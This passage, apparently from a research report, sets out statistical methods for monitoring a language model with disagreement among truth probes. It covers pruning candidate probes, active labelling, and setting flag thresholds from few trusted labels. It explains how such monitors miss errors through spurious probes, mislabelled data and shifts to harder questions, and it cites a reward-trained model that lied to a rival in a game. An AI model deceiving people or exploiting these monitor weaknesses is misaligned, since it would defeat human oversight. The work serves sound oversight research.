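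Luck decides whether a candidate near the pass mark passes. The test with 50 labels drops a candidate with 80 percent accuracy in about two out of three random draws of labels. A pass mark can also let through a useless candidate when most statements have the same answer. If 90 percent of the statements are false, a candidate that calls everything false will match about 45 of 50 labels and pass. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem.

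### Dropping only candidates shown to be worse

A more cautious rule keeps every candidate that the labels have not shown to be worse than another. Statisticians call the result a confidence set. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use an inequality that gives a simple version. With N candidates and m randomly drawn labels, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate's measured accuracy is within ε of its real one, where

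ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2m )

For eight candidates, 50 labels and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.24. Two measured accuracies could be off by that much in opposite directions, so the overseer could drop only candidates that score at least 48 percentage points below the best. In the worked example, the gap between strong and weak is 25 points, so every candidate would normally stay. By the same inequality, 185 labels would be enough to pick the best candidate when it leads the next by 25 points.

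The bound is loose partly because it ignores the fact that all the candidates answered the same statements. A paired comparison makes use of this. For two candidates, the overseer looks only at labelled statements on which their verdicts differ, where exactly one of them must be right. If the two were equally accurate, each would win half of these contests on average. When one candidate wins w out of n contests, the chance of a result at least that lopsided is

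p = Σ C(n, k) 0.5ⁿ, for k from w to n

The overseer drops any of the eight candidates that another beats with a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.0071. The most accurate candidate is dropped only if at least one of its seven comparisons wrongly favors the other candidate. Each comparison has at most a 0.71 percent chance of making this error, so the chance of dropping the most accurate candidate is at most 5 percent.

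A strong and a weak candidate in the worked example differ on about 16 of the 50 labelled statements. The paired test removes the weak one if the strong one is right on 14 of those 16 (p = 0.002), but keeps it if the strong one is right on only 13 (p = 0.011). Comparing a weak candidate with one strong candidate removes it about 78 percent of the time, and comparing it with all five raises that chance. The paired test can therefore keep a weak candidate that the pass mark would have dropped, but the overseer doesn't have to guess in advance what accuracy is good enough.

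The 5 percent limit protects the candidate that is most accurate on statements like the labelled ones, which may not be the candidate that tracks truth. If some trusted labels repeat a popular mistake, a candidate that tracks human opinion matches those labels and the truth-tracking one does not.

### Why labels miss spurious candidates

Suppose a candidate tracks what a person would say, and people are wrong about 1 percent of statements. A random draw of 50 labels has a 61 percent chance of containing none of those statements. Even if it contains one, a single extra error will rarely take an otherwise good candidate below a pass mark of 42 out of 50.

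A search without labels has no built-in protection against weak or spurious candidates. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this for CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. If h is any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the text ends in a certain word, then a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss. The consistency penalty is zero because the two outputs add up to 1, and the confidence penalty is zero because one of them is always 0. They did not prove that a linear probe can represent every such feature or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

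In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. On one model, Chinchilla, probes trained without labels told positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In the second experiment, the prompt stated the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They caution that these probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

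The third experiment comes closest to an overseer's situation. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on the 13 other topics. They differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. An overseer with labels only for the other topics would have had no reason to remove either group.

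A disagreement flag would probably have worked in the third experiment and failed in the second. If half of all probes follow Alice, the chance that eight chosen at random all do or all don't is below 1 percent, so texts about companies would almost certainly raise flags. In the second experiment, the CCS probes generally followed Alice, so few would have disagreed. This is an inference from the results of Farquhar and colleagues, who report how often CCS agreed with another method that uses no labels, but not how often the CCS probes disagreed with one another.

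### Labelling the statements where candidates disagree

Random labels are an inefficient way to tell good candidates apart. Two strong candidates in the worked example differ on 9.5 percent of statements, so only about 5 of 50 random labels help show which is better. If the overseer can choose what to label, choosing statements the candidates disagree on makes every label useful for comparing them.

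Lee and colleagues based a method called DivDis on this idea. It first trains a network with several output heads, each a separate classifier. All the heads learn to fit the same labelled data, but training also pushes their predictions on unlabelled data towards statistical independence. In an example from the paper, every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and one labelled picture of a cow in a desert shows which head recognises the animal.

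To find such pictures, DivDis gives each unlabelled case a score,

D = Σ |fᵢ − fⱼ|, summed over all pairs of heads

where fᵢ is the output of head i. A person labels the cases with the highest scores, and the method keeps the head that is most accurate on them.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on image collections in which a misleading feature matched the label perfectly throughout the training data. In one collection's training data, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. With 4 labels from pictures without that pattern, DivDis had higher accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds over land, than two methods that trained on 128. In a different image task, one label for an image on which the two heads disagreed was enough to pick the better head, while labelling randomly chosen images worked with 32 labels.

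These were image classifiers, and most of the tests used only two heads, so the savings may be smaller for a larger set of truth probes. The method also needs at least one good candidate to select. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two networks trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the worst group was 36.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for DivDis, presumably because both ordinary networks had learned the background. An overseer whose probes all track the same spurious feature would have the same problem.

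The score D ranks cases in the same order as the mean pairwise gap, so with many candidates an even split scores higher than a single strong dissent. That is a defect in a flag, but it makes sense for choosing which cases to label. If eight candidates never erred at random, labelling a case where they split four to four would eliminate four of them whatever the answer, and three labels on even splits could identify the right one. Real candidates do err at random, so the overseer should collect several labels and use the paired test instead of dropping a candidate after one mistake. The overseer should also orient the candidates first, because a reversed candidate contradicts the others almost everywhere and its conflicts would fill the top of the list.

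*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to removing candidates one by one. Its method, CODA, updates the probability that each candidate is the most accurate as labels come in, and it chooses the next example to label to reduce the uncertainty about which one is. On 26 image and text tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and with fewer than 100 in over 80 percent of cases.

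CODA poses a particular risk for truth probes because it initially treats the candidates' combined verdict as correct. If most candidates track human opinion, a truth-tracking candidate's initial estimated accuracy drops with each misconception it correctly rejects. Trusted labels can correct this only if they include such misconceptions.

### Why contested labels cannot set the threshold

Contested statements are useful for comparing candidates because they are unusual, but that also makes them misleading for estimating how often the flag is wrong. If the overseer removes the weak candidates from the worked example, sign disagreement flags about 452 of the 2,000 statements, of which 352 are false alarms. If the overseer then labels 50 of the flagged statements, the reference will be right on about 39 of them. All 39 are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate appears to be 100 percent when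 it is actually 18.5 percent. A threshold chosen to lower the apparent rate would be far too strict.

Weighting each label by the number of statements it represents can correct the bias if every statement had a known chance of selection. But DivDis takes only the statements with the highest scores, so most statements have no chance of selection and weighting can't correct the bias.

Even when a correction is possible, it needs many labels. Suppose the overseer labels 45 of the 452 flagged statements and 5 of the 1,548 others. Each of the 5 is then weighted to represent about 310 statements. If the reference is wrong on one of them, the estimated number of missed errors rises from 0 to about 310, although the reference makes only about 100 errors in total. Kay and colleagues say this instability is why older methods that rely on such weights need so many labels.

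The random labels used for pruning aren't suitable for setting the threshold either. Candidates survived pruning partly by luck on those 50 statements, so they look more accurate there than they are, and the false-alarm rate looks too low. The 80 labels reserved for the threshold should therefore be a separate random draw.

### Why combining candidates does not solve the problem

An overseer could keep the spurious candidates, add up all the candidates' scores, and hope that the misleading features cancel out. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than the models Farquhar and colleagues used.

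Their first task was to say which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. They then added features unrelated to correctness. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This is probably because the model represents the professor's opinion more prominently than the other two features.

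A second task used political statements from a fact-checking website. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method without labels for the task tracked the statement's political leaning more closely than its correctness. The exception was a weighted sum of probes based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. In a third task, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. The probes, including the sums, tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

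Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the sums, each with 128 or 256 probes. One, consensus weighting, adds the probes one at a time. A probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the running total on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This sets each probe's sign but gives all probes equal influence, so the sum follows whatever feature most of them track. If a truth-tracking probe disagrees with the total on more than half of the examples, the rule flips its sign, and its output then counts against the truth.

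The other weighting uses accuracy on an easy task with known answers, comparing the sizes of two numbers:

weight ∝ exp( (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1 )

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the easy task gets about 12 times the weight of one with 0.70. This weighting reduces the influence of weak probes but not of spurious ones that do well on the easy task. People rarely get number comparisons wrong, so a probe that tracks human opinion could receive close to the maximum weight.

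A shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), concludes that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)". Scaling the probes' scores to equal variance before adding them made results worse in the test with the professor. This is some evidence against equal-variance scaling, although the test summed the scores rather than combining them into a flag.

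The success on the political statements still suggests that some of the principal components carried information about factual correctness, even though the most prominent one tracked political leaning. A flag might have shown that conflict directly. Canavan and colleagues reported how accurate the sums were but not how often individual probes disagreed, so we don't know how many reviews the flag would have required.

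### The case for keeping spurious candidates

Once the overseer removes a candidate, its disagreement with the reference can no longer trigger a flag. Suppose the reference tracks human opinion, but the overseer thinks it tracks truth and removes the only candidate that contradicts it on misconceptions. Every misconception then goes through without a flag. Removing the wrong candidate can hide a whole class of errors in this way, while keeping one by mistake leads to extra reviews.

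A spurious candidate can be worth keeping even when the overseer knows what it tracks. For example, if a candidate that tracks what a person would say disagrees with the reference, the model may hold a view that people would reject. If the reference is right, the flag counts as a false alarm, but the overseer may still want to know that the model departs from accepted opinion. Reviewers should research these flags carefully, because a reviewer who answers from memory is likely to repeat the common misconception and side with the spurious candidate.

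The reason to remove weak or spurious candidates is that every extra candidate adds false alarms. Adding a fifth strong rival to the four in the worked example creates about 77 more in 2,000 statements, and a spurious rival that is equally accurate on ordinary statements adds at least as many. That is tolerable for one or two rivals, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many truth-like features, where Burns expected few. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions, would help a model predict text from the internet. If each produced a candidate, the false alarms would grow as described earlier, and disagreement between the candidates for opposing political groups would flag almost every contested political claim.

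Much of this disagreement depends on whether the overseer can show what a candidate tracks, which requires labelled cases where the possible targets have different answers. Jayabahu studied a reward-trained model that lied to the rival every time. Probes trained only on ally turns had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival turns, while probes trained on both kinds of turn reached 1.000. The second group also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rival turns. But an AUROC of 0.006 on the labelled rival turns clearly shows that a probe isn't tracking truth there.

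Passing one such test does not guarantee that a candidate tracks truth elsewhere. Jayabahu applied probes trained on both kinds of turn to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities. In one model their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although newly trained probes could recover the bit perfectly. Failing one test is also not a good reason to discard a candidate everywhere. All eight published probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined failed at least one of three tests, so discarding every probe that failed a test would have left none.

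The overseer can therefore remove weak candidates using random labels, but should keep a suspected spurious candidate unless labelled cases show what it tracks, the reference passes on those cases, and reviewers can't handle the extra flags. As with near-copies, it helps to save the removed probes for later checks.

### Giving weak candidates less weight

A weighted vote can keep a weak candidate but give it less influence. The overseer adds up the weights of the rivals that contradict the reference and flags the statement if the total reaches a threshold. If the candidates err independently, the natural weight for one with accuracy a is its log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)). A strong candidate with 95% accuracy then gets a weight of 2.94, and a weak one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85.

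The table applies this to the worked example. The last two columns cover the unfavourable case from the start of this section, in which the strong rivals always agree with the reference.

| Threshold on total weight | Rivals that must dissent | False-alarm rate, independent errors | Errors caught, strong rivals copy the reference | False-alarm rate in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | any one | 72.1% | 97 of 100 | 65.7% |
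| 1.6 | one strong or two weak | 36.1% | 78 of 100 | 21.6% |
| 2.5 | one strong or three weak | 20.7% | 34 of 100 | 2.7% |
| 2.9 | one strong | 18.5% | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The threshold of 2.5 looks like the best compromise. If errors are independent, it raises only about 42 more false alarms than removing the weak candidates would. If the strong rivals are copies of the reference, it still catches about a third of the errors, and 40 percent of its flags mark real errors. These figures assume that the three weak candidates err independently of one another. If they share most of their errors, they will often dissent together even when the reference is right.

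Uncertainty in the labels also makes the weights uncertain. A strong candidate matches all 50 pruning labels about 8 percent of the time, and when it does, its log-odds are infinite. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each candidate's count keeps the weight finite.

Weights based on random labels share a limitation with the pass mark, because a spurious candidate that does well on checkable statements gets a high weight. They can also prevent the truth-tracking candidate from raising a flag without support from other rivals if it looks weak on the labelled statements. An overseer can reduce that danger by applying the weights only to clearly weak candidates and letting every other rival raise a flag alone.

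## Setting the threshold with few trusted labels

Any graded measure of disagreement, such as the probability gap or the opposing probability, needs a threshold above which the overseer flags a statement. To set it, the worked example reserves 80 trusted labels, drawn at random from the same source as the unlabelled statements and not used in any earlier step. How much 80 labels can guarantee depends on what the overseer wants to limit.

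### What the labels can control

| What the overseer limits | Statements needed to estimate it | Number in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Labelled statements the reference got right | about 76 |
| Share of errors missed | Labelled statements the reference got wrong | about 4 |
| Error rate among unflagged statements | Labelled statements without a flag | most of the 80 |
| Total number of flags | Any statements, labelled or not | 2,000 |

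The total number of flags is the easiest to control. Suppose reviewers can check 200 of the 2,000 unlabelled statements. The overseer computes the measure for all 2,000 and sets the threshold at the 201st largest value, which leaves 200 above it. With that many statements, the share of later statements flagged should be between about 9 and 11 percent. This budget also caps false alarms, because 200 flags can cover at most 10.5 percent of the roughly 1,900 right answers. But the overseer still doesn't know how many of the 200 flags are caught errors. The overseer should keep the threshold fixed from then on, because recomputing it for every batch would flag 10 percent of each batch even if the candidates had started to disagree far more often.

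The overseer may care most about the error rate among unflagged statements, and with a budget already in place, all 80 labels can be used to measure it. About 72 of the 80 labelled statements would have no flag. If the reference is right on all 72, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that it is wrong on less than 4.1 percent of unflagged statements. The overseer learns little from this, because the reference is wrong on only about 5 percent of all statements. To show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, the overseer would need 598 labelled, unflagged statements with no errors.

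Neyman-Pearson classification limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. The limit usually goes on the more serious error, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. For an overseer, that is normally a miss, but four examples are too few to set a useful limit on misses. The limit has to go on false alarms, since more labels are available for measuring them.

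An overseer who had many labelled errors could limit both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) does this with two thresholds and leaves cases between them undecided. If a single threshold can satisfy both limits, the two thresholds coincide and no case is left undecided.

### Why matching the observed rate fails

Picking the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5 percent of the labelled right answers can still give a true false-alarm rate above 5 percent. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method in a simulation. They drew 1,000 scores, about half from a normal distribution centred on 0 and half from one centred on 2, and chose the threshold from the scores in the first group. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of data, and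 the true rate was above 5 percent in about half of them. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the observed rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

The threshold comes from a random sample, so it is about as likely to land below the right value as above it. More labels make the overshoot smaller but not much rarer. Overfitting can't explain the failures, because the simulation had no classifier to fit.

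*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading neural networks for molecular data, when used to screen molecules for properties such as causing cancer, can exceed the intended error rate in 70 to 90 percent of repeated experiments. The paper attributes this to scores that are unstable when samples are small and one class is rare.

### The order-statistic rule

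Tong, Feng and Li's remedy is to choose the threshold by its rank among the labelled values, leaving a margin in case the labelled sample is unrepresentative. Applying this to a disagreement flag takes four steps.

1. Take the n labelled statements that the reference answered correctly.
2. Compute the disagreement measure for each one and sort the values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
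4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest value, where k is the smallest rank for which v(k) ≤ δ.

The quantity v(k) is the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α:

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

The formula comes from comparing the chosen threshold with the ideal one, which the measure exceeds on exactly a share α of right answers. The chosen threshold is the k-th smallest labelled value, so it is too low when at least k of the n labelled values fall below the ideal threshold. Each value does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of setting the threshold too low is a binomial probability. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the candidates. If several statements have tied values, the formula overstates the risk, which is the safe direction.

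Ties can still make the rule useless. With five candidates, the minority vote share can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If even one right answer has a share of 0.4 and the rule sets the threshold at the largest value, no statement can exceed it, so nothing is flagged. The rule therefore works best with measures that take many values.

The highest threshold the rule can choose is the largest of the n values. The chance that even this one is too low is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring that chance to be at most δ gives the smallest usable sample:

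n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms (α) | Confidence (1 − δ) | Right answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 22 |
| 10 percent | 95 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 90 percent | 45 |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 95 percent | 299 |

(Tong and colleagues print the 29 and the 45 the other way round, but their formula gives the values shown here.)

These counts include only statements that the reference got right. If the reference is 95 percent accurate, we need to label about 62 randomly chosen statements to get 59 that it got right. If it is 70 percent accurate, we need about 84, and labeling 80 would give us at least 59 only about a quarter of the time.

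Other fields run into the same minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a lung cancer dataset in which only 31 of 181 patients have the rarer type of cancer, too few for the rule to guarantee a 5 percent limit on misdiagnosing them. The paper's alternative has no minimum sample, because it assumes that the data follow normal distributions and calculates the threshold from the fitted curve. An overseer could try this on the candidates' scores, but the threshold would depend on the far end of the curve. With only a few dozen labeled statements, almost none would fall there, so the overseer couldn't check whether the curve fits.

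### The conformal quantile

Conformal prediction is a popular family of methods that can set a threshold from as few as 19 right answers. It picks the value at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, which for n = 19 and α = 0.05 is the 19th, the largest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the same rule as a correction to matching the observed rate. Instead of allowing a share α of the labelled values above the threshold, the method allows only

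α′ = α − (1 − α)/n

With 19 values, α′ is exactly 0, so none may lie above the threshold.

The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent on average over all the sets of labels the overseer might have drawn. The overseer has only one set. For a given set, the true rate follows a Beta distribution, which with 19 values has a simple form:

P(true rate > r) = (1 − r)¹⁹

The true rate is above 5 percent in 37.7 percent of draws and above 10 percent in 13.5 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of such a distribution, while the tail determines how often a set of labels produces a bad threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the tail to calculate how many examples are needed for a chosen level of confidence.

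The order-statistic rule keeps the rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces such guarantees to work on "tolerance regions" in the 1940s, long before conformal prediction. It also shows that any method with this guarantee has an average rate of at most ε + δ − εδ, which is 9.75 percent when ε and δ are both 5 percent. With 59 right answers, the order-statistic rule's average rate is one in 60, or 1.7 percent, far below this bound.

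A guarantee that holds on average is reasonable for someone who sets many thresholds, because good draws of labels can offset bad ones. An overseer who sets one threshold and keeps it for months may be stuck with a bad draw, so a guarantee with a stated confidence is the better choice.

### The threshold in the worked example

Suppose the overseer has removed the three weak candidates and measures disagreement by the probability gap. The reference is right on 76 of the 80 labelled statements. Each of the methods above would set the threshold at one of the largest gaps among those 76.

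| Threshold | Method that chooses it for a 5 percent target | Chance the true rate exceeds 5 percent | Average true rate | Upper limit at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Order-statistic rule | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Second largest | None | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Third largest | Conformal quantile | 26.1% | 3.9% | 8.1% |
| Fourth largest | Matching the observed rate | 46.9% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

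At 95 percent confidence, the threshold has to be the largest gap, say 0.62. Using the second largest gap would require 93 right answers, the third largest 124, and the fourth largest 153.

Under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier for four independent rivals, a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent lets the truth-tracking rival expose 78 percent of the reference's errors. With the more cautious threshold, the largest of the 76 gaps, that falls to about 55 percent on average. An overseer who can tolerate a false-alarm limit of 10 percent at the same confidence may use the fourth-largest gap, which raises the figure to about 77 percent. Matching the observed false-alarm rate to a 5 percent target gives the same threshold, so an overseer who sets it that way can still use it but should claim a limit of 10 percent rather than 5.

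The reference is wrong on the other four labelled statements. Suppose all four have gaps above 0.62, so the flag catches them all. A flag that caught only 47 percent of errors would still catch all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the overseer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the flag catches more than 47 percent. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 90 percent, the overseer would need 29 errors, all flagged. If the reference is wrong on one statement in 20, finding that many errors would take about 580 randomly chosen statements, each with a trusted label.

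The unlabelled statements can help estimate how many errors the overseer catches. Suppose 130 of the 2,000 have gaps above 0.62. With 95 percent confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most 3.9 percent, or about 73 of 1,900 right answers. At least 57 of the 130 flags should then be caught errors, more than half of the 100 or so that the reference makes. But the figure of 100 is extrapolated from four errors in 80 labels, which are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1.4 to 12.3 percent. If the rate were 12.3 percent, there would be about 246 errors, and we could conclude from the 130 flags only that the overseer catches at least a quarter of them.

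### Measuring sign disagreement

Sign disagreement has no threshold to adjust, so the overseer can only measure its false-alarm rate and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

With the four strong rivals, sign disagreement would flag about 14 of the 76 right answers, or 18 percent. An exact binomial interval gives the range of true rates compatible with that count. If x of n right answers are flagged, the upper end is the rate at which x or fewer flags would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which x or more would. For 14 of 76, the interval runs from about 10 to 29 percent, or roughly 200 to 550 false alarms among 1,900 right answers. The unlabelled statements give a tighter upper limit. Sign disagreement flags about 452 of them, so even if every flag were a false alarm, the rate would be about 24 percent.

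If the rate is too high, the overseer can switch to the opposing probability and use the order-statistic rule to set a threshold above 0.5.

### Trying several measures on the same labels

An overseer may want to set one threshold for the probability gap and another for the opposing probability, then keep whichever works better. Either threshold could be too low by chance, and choosing the one that looks better favours lucky results. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a general solution that treats every setting as a hypothesis to test.

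The overseer lists the settings before looking at the labels. Each setting is a measure with a particular threshold, which the overseer can take from the unlabelled statements. For each one, the hypothesis is that its false-alarm rate is above α. If the setting flags x of the n right answers, the p-value is the chance of seeing so few flags when the rate is exactly α:

p = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to x

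The overseer can certify each setting whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of settings. This is the Bonferroni correction from the discussion of rivals, and it keeps the chance of any wrong certification below δ. The overseer may then choose any certified setting, even by using the same labels, because the guarantee covers all of them at once.

If the overseer corrected for testing 1,001 thresholds for one measure, they would need 194 right answers to certify any of them. Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction, provided that the order of the tests is fixed in advance. The overseer works down from the highest threshold, tests each against the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. For a single measure, this ends at practically the same threshold as the order-statistic rule.

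With several measures, the overseer can run one sequence for each and divide δ equally among them. The labels needed grow slowly.

| Measures tried | Right answers needed for 5 percent at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 72 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 104 |

The 76 right answers in the worked example are enough to set thresholds for two measures. If each measure's threshold is its largest value on those answers, the chance that either measure's true false-alarm rate is above 5 percent is at most 4.1 percent.

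Four labelled errors are too few to reliably distinguish the opposing probability from the probability gap, but the overseer can compare how many unlabelled statements each one flags. Suppose the opposing probability flags 180 and the gap flags 110. Each can raise at most about 95 false alarms, which is 5 percent of 1,900. The opposing probability must therefore catch at least about 85 errors, while the gap might catch as few as about 15.

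The choice of p-value matters a great deal with so few labels. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets out the same procedure with a more general formula, known as Hoeffding's, which also covers losses other than yes or no:

p = e^(−2n(α − r)²)

Here r is the observed rate, and Hoeffding's formula applies when r is below α. For 76 right answers with no flags, the formula gives 0.68, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.02. With Hoeffding's formula, the overseer would need 600 right answers instead of 59. The binomial calculation is always available because a false alarm either happens or doesn't.

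The framework can also test two limits together by taking the larger of the two p-values. In the worked example, if the overseer wants to miss at most 10 percent of errors and the flag catches all four, the p-value for misses is still 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so four errors are again too few to support the limit.

The closest thing to a test of such a flag is an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on image classifiers. They tried to flag pictures unlike those in a standard collection while falsely flagging at most 5 percent of ordinary pictures and limiting errors on the pictures left unflagged. They allowed a 10 percent chance of breaking either limit. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, their best method broke a limit about 10 percent of the time, as designed, and it flagged more than 99 percent of pictures from a different collection. But each run used 8,000 labelled pictures, and pictures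 from another collection are probably easier to detect than a reference probe's mistakes. The experiment confirms that the statistical method works as designed, but it gives little evidence of how many errors a disagreement flag would catch.

### Reusing labels from earlier steps

The overseer can't add the 70 labels used earlier, 20 for orientation and 50 for pruning, to the 80 without losing the guarantee, which holds only if the labels weren't used to build the measure. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* covers the simplest case, in which someone sets a threshold for each of two models and keeps the model with the lower error on the same data. The guarantee holds for each model alone but not for the model selected this way.

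Setting the threshold on the same labels used for pruning does the most harm, because the surviving candidates were partly lucky on those labels. A candidate that is right on 80 percent of statements makes 10 errors on 50 labels on average, but it survives pruning only if it gets at least 42 right, which allows 8 errors at most.

The orientation labels are less of a problem, because almost any 20 labels would have given a strong candidate the same orientation. Adding them would bring the number of right answers to about 95, just enough to use the second-largest gap as the threshold. But if the overseer also used them for temperature or Platt scaling, the probabilities that go into the gap have been fitted to them. Adding them would raise the average false-alarm rate from 1.3 to 2.1 percent, so the flag would catch only a few more errors, and the overseer would lose the formal guarantee.

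Splitting the data several times makes better use of all 150 labels. Tong, Feng and Li randomly divide their data into one part for training the classifier and another for setting the threshold, repeat this with new splits, and let the resulting classifiers vote. In their simulations, voting kept the prioritised error under control and made the other error lower and less variable. An overseer could redraw the groups of 20, 50 and 80 labels, repeat the orientation, pruning and threshold steps each time, and flag a statement when most of the resulting rules flag it. This takes little compute for linear probes, but no one seems to have tried it on them. The evidence that voting keeps the prioritised error within its limit comes from simulations, not a proof.

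Once the threshold is set, the candidates and their calibration must stay fixed. Any change that can raise the measure, such as adding a rival candidate, voids the guarantee.

### Mislabelled statements

If a trusted label is wrong and the reference makes the same mistake, the statement counts as one the reference got right. A good flag gives such a statement a high value, which raises the threshold.

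Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) studied this effect for the order-statistic rule in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. In one of their examples, 15 percent of the cases labelled normal belong to the other class. A threshold that 5 percent of the cases labelled normal exceed then has a true false-alarm rate of only 0.6 percent. Their distributions imply that the miss rate rises from 36 to 70 percent. False alarms stay within the limit, but one cannot tell from the labels how many errors the flag now misses.

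The order-statistic rule is most fragile when it uses the largest value, because a single mislabelled statement can then set the threshold. Suppose 1 percent of trusted labels are wrong. If those mistakes are independent of the reference's own errors, the chance that any of the 80 labels hides an error by the reference is only about 4 percent. But if the wrong labels come from popular misconceptions, and the reference tracks what a person would say, every wrong label hides an error, and the chance that the 80 labels include at least one is 55 percent. If the truth-tracking candidate contradicts the reference on that statement with a gap of 0.9, the threshold becomes 0.9 instead of 0.62, and the overseer loses most of the other flags.

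The overseer can guard against this by researching the few labelled statements with the largest gaps before fixing the threshold, since only those affect it. Whoever does this research should not know how the answer would move the threshold. Throwing out a statement that the reference actually got right would make the threshold too low.

Yao and colleagues also developed an adjusted rule that lowers the threshold to compensate for mislabelling. It requires an estimate of the number of wrong labels that does not exceed the real number. They found that estimates that are right on average fail to keep false alarms within the limit at the stated confidence. The method also assumes that mislabelled cases are typical of their true class, but popular misconceptions are not typical. It needs enough labelled errors to estimate how the measure behaves on them, and four are too few.

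An overseer could also get more labels from a language model acting as a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a statistical test that uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, then allows for both the judge's errors and the uncertainty in those estimates. The trusted labels used to check the judge would have to come from the same 80. A judge trained on human text may also share the reference's misconceptions, and correcting for its average error rate would not reveal which statements are affected.

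## Checking the flag on questions unlike the labelled ones

All the guarantees for the threshold assume that the labelled statements and the new ones come from the same source. Statements from a different source have a different ideal threshold, and a threshold set from the labelled values has no guarantee for them, even under the order-statistic rule. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), which uses similar thresholds to limit the errors of reasoning models, notes that this kind of shift tends to break all guarantees.

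An overseer will often face questions unlike the labelled ones, because people can only label what they can check. The candidate probes agree more on the labelled questions, which are usually easier than the ones the overseer most wants help with.

### How easy labels distort the threshold

Suppose an overseer has four independent rivals and sets a threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms on easy questions. Under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, that threshold is 2.23 standard deviations above a rival's average score against a correct reference. On hard questions, each rival's output favours the right answer less strongly, so its score moves towards contradicting the reference.

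| Average move on hard questions, in standard deviations | False alarms at the old threshold | Threshold that restores 5 percent | Chance that the truth-tracking rival crosses the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.23 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.73 | 60% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.23 | 41% |

A shift of one standard deviation raises the number of false alarms per 1,000 right answers from 50 to about 370. A higher threshold brings the number back down, but the truth-tracking rival then exposes about half as many of the reference's errors. Even 41 percent is optimistic, because it assumes the rival is as confident on hard questions as on easy ones.

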